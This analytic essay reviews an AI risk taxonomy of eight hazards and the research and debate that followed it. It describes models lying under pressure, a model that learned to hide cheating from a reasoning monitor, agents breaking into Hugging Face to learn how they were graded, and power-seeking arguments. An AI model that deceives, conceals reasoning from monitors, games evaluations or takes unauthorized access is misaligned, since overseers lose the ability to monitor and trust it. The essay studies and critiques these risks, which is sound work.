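One objection is that the answers depend on how the question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this, so they asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that habitually chooses "A" then appears indifferent between the options instead of appearing to prefer one. The method also cannot show whether a model would make the same choices when allocating medicine, for example, as when answering a questionnaire. If asked directly, GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's. Mazeika and colleagues treat its pattern of choices as better evidence of its values, but the denial is also an answer to a question, so giving it less weight needs a justification.

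The exchange rates are especially fragile. Mazeika and colleagues calculate them from logarithmic curves, and if two curves have the same slope, halving the gap between them cuts a rate of ten to one to about three to one. The coherence of the models' answers is harder to dismiss, because random answers would not fit together so well. But coherent answers could come from regularities in the training text, and the study gives much less evidence that the preferences they express would guide what a model does over a long task.

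### Deception

Hendrycks and Mazeika give three reasons why an AI system might deceive people without malice. Deceiving people can be an easier way to win their approval than earning it. A system that can deceive has more options than one that is always honest. And a monitored system can gain by behaving well only while it is being watched. They fear that once such a system had passed its tests or grown strong enough, it could stop behaving well, in a "treacherous turn".

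Whether deception earns more reward than honesty depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.5, a convincing false report earns 1, and a false report that is caught earns −1. If the chance of getting caught is *q*, a false report earns 1 − 2*q* on average, which is more than honest work earns only when *q* is below 25%. Better monitoring should therefore discourage deception, but it can also teach a system to hide its deception. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained the model heavily against it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

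The appendix illustrates the problem for monitoring with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests. The case shows that a machine can pass an inspection and violate emissions limits afterwards. But people at Volkswagen designed the deception, whereas the hazard requires an AI system to develop one without anybody planning it. Baker and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that this can happen, though concealing a cheat on a programming task is very different from planning to overpower humanity. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. A similar test of an AI system would have to be one the system could not distinguish from ordinary use.

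It is also hard to tell deception from error, because a false statement might be either. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which Mazeika and Hendrycks co-wrote, separates the two by finding out what a model believes. In the paper's terms, a model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it says something that contradicts its belief in order to make someone think the statement is true.

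The benchmark has about 1,500 examples, each concerning a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, perhaps while drafting a press statement. They then ask about the same fact neutrally, several times, and count the answer as a belief only if the model answers consistently. If its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, they record a lie. They do not count refusals or evasive answers as lies.

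The researchers list lie rates for ten models, ranging from 27% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A more accurate system may therefore score better on a test of truthfulness without being more honest. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models now in use lie.

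Ren and colleagues assume only that a model has beliefs in the modest sense of answering neutral questions consistently, though some people doubt that language models have beliefs at all. When they later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, its answers matched their labels 84% of the time. A more serious limitation is that the pressure comes from the prompt. A model that writes a false press statement for its user is lying, but perhaps because it is too obedient. The deception that Hendrycks and Mazeika fear would serve the system's own goals, and a high lie rate on MASK doesn't show that a model has such goals.

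### Power-seeking

According to the appendix, power helps agents achieve their goals, and "it has been shown" that they therefore have incentives to acquire and keep it. This claim rests on a theorem. An AI system with great power and the wrong values would be dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that political leaders want the most powerful AI for themselves, and quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. That is a reason to expect powerful systems, but a system that a government puts in charge has not sought power itself.

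Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, studied agents that always choose the best course for a given reward. Suppose such an agent can go left, to a single outcome, or right, to a choice of three, and each outcome has a random reward drawn independently from the same distribution. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best three times in four. With 99 outcomes on the right, it would be best 99 times in 100. If the outcome on the left is being switched off, most random rewards favor staying on.

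Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They also construct a case in which a move leads to a more powerful position but is no more likely to be the best one, so the result is not true by definition.

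The theorem shows less than the appendix suggests. It covers most reward functions, not all, and developers do not choose rewards at random. If they reliably gave the highest reward for shutting down on request, the best move in the example would always be left. The theorem also concerns optimal behavior, while training produces systems that are not optimal and may not aim at reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not generally optimize the reward used to train them. Training strengthens behavior that earned reward, but this need not produce a system that pursues reward.

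The philosopher David Thorstad also sets out five challenges to the leading theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, in which AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that the theorems do not establish it. A system can prefer three options to one without seeking that much power.

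Defenders can answer part of this, because Turner later extended the theorems to agents that are not optimal, including some that settle for a good enough outcome. The extension depends on whether the same decision procedure could be directed at many different goals. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends what he calls an "important kernel of truth", that power, on several definitions, is useful for a wide range of goals. But he also finds that in many situations no option clearly gives more power than another, so the principle does not help predict what an agent will do. He does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

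*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that training can remove the tendency to seek power. Power often produces results that people reward, so penalizing visible power-seeking might teach a system to do it discreetly. This answers the objection that developers choose the rewards, since they can only reward what they see, but it does not answer Thorstad's objection about scale.

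Evidence of power-seeking in real systems was thin for years. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) described it as weak and suggested that models were not yet goal-directed enough to seek power. In *Utility Engineering*, models' preferences correlated moderately with gaining non-coercive power, but the correlation did not grow with scale. Larger models also tended to be strongly averse to coercive power. These findings count somewhat against the hazard, if stated preferences are a guide to behavior.

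In 2026, AI agents took access that nobody had given them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic partly attributed the break-ins to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Access was useful to these agents for the reason Hendrycks and Mazeika give, that it helps with other goals. But breaking into a system to finish one task falls far short of acquiring and keeping power.

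### METR's review of the current risk

Companies now have to judge such behavior in models they already use. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. Its stated limitations include several of the worries from 2022: models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognize tests more often than Anthropic realizes.

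METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

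The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their conclusion is reassuring only while the models remain limited. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research.

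## Later versions of the list and its critics

### The web list of 2023

The eight hazards reached a general audience in 2023, some under new names. In April, Business Insider's *An AI safety expert outlined a range of speculative doomsday scenarios* (2023) described all eight beside a graphic from CAIS, calling proxy misspecification "proxy gaming" and emergent functionality "emergent goals". By late May, CAIS's website had its own list of eight examples of AI risk. A repost, DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk*, gives them as weaponization, misinformation, proxy gaming, enfeeblement, value lock-in, emergent goals, deception and power-seeking behavior. The repost seems to paraphrase CAIS's descriptions, but Business Insider had already used all of these names except "misinformation", which replaced "eroded epistemics".

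The new names are easier to understand, but two of them are narrower than the old ones. "Misinformation" doesn't cover true claims, which a chatbot can also use to persuade people. "Emergent goals" leaves out unexpected capabilities, for which there is better evidence than for unexpected goals.

Business Insider also misdescribed deception as something people might train an AI system to do, while Hendrycks and Mazeika feared that a system would learn to deceive without anyone intending it. Hendrycks told the outlet that AI companies would not pause to work on safety because their competitors "would be able to race ahead". Competition had no entry of its own among the eight hazards, but two months later it became one of CAIS's four main categories of AI risk.

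### The extinction statement and Cristianini's objection

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

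The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* illustrated the statement with four hazards from CAIS's website, in words Hendrycks and Mazeika had written for machine-learning researchers a year earlier. Misinformation could "undermine collective decision-making", and regimes could "enforce narrow values through pervasive surveillance and oppressive censorship". Both phrases come from the 2022 appendix. The paper's main text had already compared enfeeblement to the film *WALL-E*, in which people depend on machines for everything.

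The four hazards the BBC listed were weaponization, eroded epistemics, value lock-in and enfeeblement. It left out proxy misspecification, emergent functionality, deception and power-seeking, the hazards in which an AI system might turn against people. As a result, most of the examples its readers saw illustrating a warning about extinction were hazards that might not kill anyone.

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, objected to this mismatch in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* (2023). Cristianini accepted that the hazards on CAIS's website were serious but found it unclear how any except weaponization could lead to extinction, and argued that the burden of explaining this is on those who make the claim. The article named the same four hazards as the BBC and summarized the rest as "and so on", so it did not discuss power-seeking AI, which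 has a more obvious connection to extinction. But the 2022 appendix doesn't describe how a power-seeking system would kill everyone either.

One reply is that the list was never only about extinction, since the paper's definition of existential risk also covers permanent losses in which nobody dies. This is a good defense of the paper, but it doesn't apply to CAIS's website, which presented the list as background to a statement about extinction.

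Another reply is that the hazards could combine. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, June 2023) includes a section on connections between risks. Military competition, for example, could lead to more powerful and more autonomous weapons, which would make a loss of control deadlier. Hendrycks had made a related point in an email to CBS MoneyWatch, saying that people might come to depend on AI so much that they could not simply shut it down (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*). In this scenario, enfeeblement would reduce the ability to cope, a term in the 2022 risk equation, without killing anyone.

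This shows how the other hazards could contribute to extinction, but not how likely that is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an arms race puts AI systems in charge of major weapons, a 10% chance that people then lose control of them, and a 10% chance that this kills everyone. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.5%. The overview gives no probabilities for these steps, so it only partly meets Cristianini's request for a specific explanation.

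Cristianini also complained that CAIS's main example of weaponization was chemical weapons, which are already banned. A ban does not stop terrorists, but chemical weapons are still a poor example because a gas cannot spread from person to person as a virus can. The overview gives more space to engineered pandemics. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already had the skills and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI could greatly increase that number. They note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its detection. But even the overview, which has the most detailed account of weaponization, describes a fictional bioterrorist attack that kills millions of people, far short of extinction.

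### Narayanan's objection, in 2023 and 2026

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the BBC that AI was "nowhere near capable enough" for such disasters, and that talk of them distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI also worried more about the present. But one of her concerns was that misinformation would end up "fracturing reality", which is very close to eroded epistemics.

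Hendrycks replied that present and future risks "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically", because work on today's problems can help with later ones. That is true of some research. Better detection of unusual behavior could catch a hacker today and a dangerous AI system later. But attention and money are limited and, for example, work on biased hiring software does little to prevent an engineered pandemic.

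Narayanan's remark about capability was consistent with the 2022 paper, which had described the risks as mainly in the future. He disagreed with Hendrycks and Mazeika about whether to start preparing for them. Three years later, AI agents were breaking into real computer systems, and Narayanan no longer based his argument on AI being weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defense.

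Their argument is strongest against enfeeblement, which requires thousands of organizations to hand over important decisions to AI. If hospitals, courts and ministries change slowly, people have time to notice what they are losing. The argument is weaker against weaponization, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. Slow institutions could increase the danger if they are slow to fix their defenses.

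### From eight hazards to four categories

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the overview for a wide audience, with fictional stories and policy proposals. They sorted the risks by cause:

- **Malicious use** is intentional: people use AI to do harm.
- **The AI race** is structural: competition pushes companies and countries to use AI unsafely, though nobody benefits in the end.
- **Organizational risks** are accidental: complex systems and careless institutions produce disasters.
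- **Rogue AIs** are an internal problem: the systems themselves are hard to control.

This grouping resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division into misuse, structure and accidents, but it puts AI systems that pursue the wrong goals in a separate category. The table shows where each of the eight hazards went.

| Hazard or addition | Place in the 2023 overview | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Malicious use and AI race | Lost its heading; divided between terrorists and militaries |
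| Enfeeblement | AI race | Lost its heading; became part of the discussion of an automated economy |
| Eroded epistemics | Malicious use | Renamed "persuasive AIs" |
| Proxy misspecification | Rogue AIs | Renamed "proxy gaming" |
| Value lock-in | Malicious use | Became part of "concentration of power" |
| Emergent functionality | Mainly organizational risks | Lost its heading; unexpected abilities became a reason why accidents are hard to avoid |
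| Deception | Rogue AIs | Kept its heading |
| Power-seeking | Rogue AIs | Kept its heading |
| Competition | AI race | Added as a category |
| Evolutionary pressure | AI race | Added |
| Accidents in organizations | Organizational risks | Added as a category |
| Goal drift | Rogue AIs | Added |

Some of the additions had already appeared in the main text of the 2022 paper, which discussed competition and poor safety culture as indirect causes of accidents but did not list them. The new arrangement also covers policy, which the paper had left out. Hendrycks and colleagues propose legal liability for AI developers, to discourage malicious use, and international agreements to slow the AI race. On its website, the Center for AI Safety suggests that AI companies might assign 30% of their research staff to safety.

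The overview also strengthens some of the 2022 arguments. In the appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika had said only that nations might find it hard not to build AI weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues now explained why a leader might knowingly risk extinction. They imagine a leader who believes that building a dangerous weapon carries a 10% chance of extinction, while refusing to build it carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If the weapon would prevent defeat, the leader has reason to build it whenever

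0.10 × *E* < 0.99 × *D*

where *E* is how bad the leader considers extinction and *D* how bad defeat. The leader would therefore build the weapon unless extinction seemed at least 9.9 times as bad as defeat. Two rivals who each took an independent 10% risk would together create a 19% risk. But the weapon can't save both of them from losing to the other, so at least one has miscalculated. If both understood this, they would have a strong reason to negotiate.

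On value lock-in, Hendrycks and colleagues add a reason why a regime with powerful AI might last. Dictatorships are vulnerable when the dictator dies, but AI could provide continuity because it is hard to "kill". This would work only if the AI system stayed faithful to the regime's values for generations, which they describe as difficult in the overview's section on rogue AIs. They also connect lock-in to weaponization. A government frightened by terrorism might introduce mass surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted few, who could then keep power permanently.

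The argument from evolutionary pressure is less convincing. According to the Center for AI Safety, an AI system told not to break the law has fewer options than one told to avoid getting caught, so competition could favor the second. Over time, selfish and evasive systems might spread. But people decide which systems to copy, and breeders have used similar control to make dogs tamer. Whether competition favors bad behavior depends on what customers and regulators can see, so this hazard is a version of the deception problem on the scale of a whole market.

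Accidents in organizations belonged on the list because they can happen without competition, malice or an AI system with goals of its own. CAIS's examples include Chernobyl and an accidental release of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. In a much smaller accident, researchers at OpenAI mistakenly modified a language model so that it produced "maximally bad output". CAIS recommends several layers of defense, each of which can catch what the others miss. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous fault in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. Poor safety culture is dangerous because it can weaken all the layers at once. If rushed managers weaken all three safeguards until each misses half the faults, one in eight gets through.

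Goal drift is a change in what a system aims at. Just as people may first want money for what it buys and later want it for its own sake, an AI system often rewarded in training for acquiring resources might come to pursue them as a goal. This route to power-seeking would not depend on the disputed theorems about optimal agents. CAIS supports the idea mainly by comparison with people. Its evidence from AI is that systems have learned to make tools as a step toward other goals, which does not show that making tools became a goal in itself.

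The evidence for deception improved. The best example from the time of the overview was CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Meta trained it to be honest, but it made false promises to its allies and then betrayed them. Nobody had designed this deception, as people had in the Volkswagen case in the 2022 appendix. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, though, so CICERO's behavior is weak evidence of how systems would behave in work that doesn't.

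### The textbook

Hendrycks kept the four categories in *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the first chapter of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). The third chapter uses the research areas of the 2022 paper to sort the technical hazards by the kind of work that might reduce them. It puts emergent goals under monitoring, proxy gaming under robustness, and deception and power-seeking under alignment. It treats the extreme form of each hazard separately, as a "tail risk", which is unlikely but could have very large consequences. For deception, the tail risk is a treacherous turn.

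This separation improves on the 2022 appendix, which moves from Volkswagen's emissions tests to the irreversible loss of human control within a single paragraph. Evidence that models mislead people is strong evidence for the ordinary hazard but much weaker evidence for the tail risk.

In an appendix on research problems, Hendrycks and Mazeika had given a reason for putting proxy gaming under robustness, even though robustness usually means resistance to attacks. Future developers might use one AI system to judge how well another serves human values. The system being judged could then raise its score by finding cases that the judge gets wrong, much as an attacker looks for images that fool a classifier. If the judge made fewer such mistakes, doing the task properly would become the easier way to get a high score. Fewer mistakes would not help if the judge accurately measured the wrong thing,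 such as hours watched.

### The eight as a classification

Because the eight entries overlap and differ in kind, one failure can fall under several of them. For example, a company might give an AI system a crude sales target, which is proxy misspecification. To meet the target, the system might take control of more and more of the company's accounts and hide this from auditors, and the staff might eventually forget how to run the business without it. This failure would also involve power-seeking, deception and enfeeblement. Anyone who estimated a probability for each entry and added them up would count the same disaster four times.

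Sorting hazards by cause does not remove the overlap. A military might build a cyberweapon to keep up with a rival, then carelessly lose it to terrorists who use it, and this case would fall under three of the four categories from 2023. In the 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against looking for a single "root cause" of failures in complex systems and recommend asking how various factors contributed. A list with overlapping entries suits that advice fairly well. It is also worse for researchers deciding what to work on to overlook a hazard than to list it twice.

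The most useful way to divide the risks depends on who is using the list. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* calls the existing categories "fairly subjective" and mentions a scheme based on accountability, which separates weaponization by criminals from weaponization by states. This scheme would be more useful to a legislator, since police can arrest criminals but only diplomacy or deterrence is likely to restrain a state.

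The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from many published classifications, includes the 2022 paper as document 35. The repository divides AI risks into 24 subdomains. By its definitions, the eight hazards belong mainly to seven of them:

| Hazard | Closest subdomains | Among the five most severe in MIT's survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm | Yes |
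| Enfeeblement | Loss of human agency and autonomy | No |
| Eroded epistemics | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; loss of consensus reality | No |
| Value lock-in | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Yes |
| Emergent functionality | AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Yes |
| Proxy misspecification, deception, power-seeking | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | No |

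The appendix mentions other risks, such as unemployment and competition, in its arguments for enfeeblement and weaponization. It doesn't cover fraud, environmental harm or the welfare of AI systems, and it has little on discrimination or privacy, which is reasonable for a list of existential hazards.

The survey in the table's last column is MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its organizers asked 272 experts to judge how severe the harm from each of the 24 risks could be by 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, they still put the chance above 10% for five risks, including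 the ones closest to weaponization, value lock-in and emergent functionality.

The other two of the five most severe risks were competitive dynamics and false information. The inclusion of competitive dynamics supports the decision to add the AI race in 2023. The repository defines false information as errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, so it isn't a close match for eroded epistemics, which concerns deliberate campaigns and persuasion.

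These figures estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which the organizers defined more broadly than an existential threat. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion in damage, or caused an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the damage threshold without threatening humanity's future. Even with practical measures in place, the experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, which suggests they interpreted the threshold loosely.

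The risks also overlap, as the eight hazards do. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but if they always occurred together, it would be 10%. The five-year horizon also affects the ranking. Proxy misspecification, deception and power-seeking fall under a risk outside the top five, but their worst scenarios involve systems that people can no longer control. An expert could expect those scenarios after 2030 and still consider them the greatest danger.
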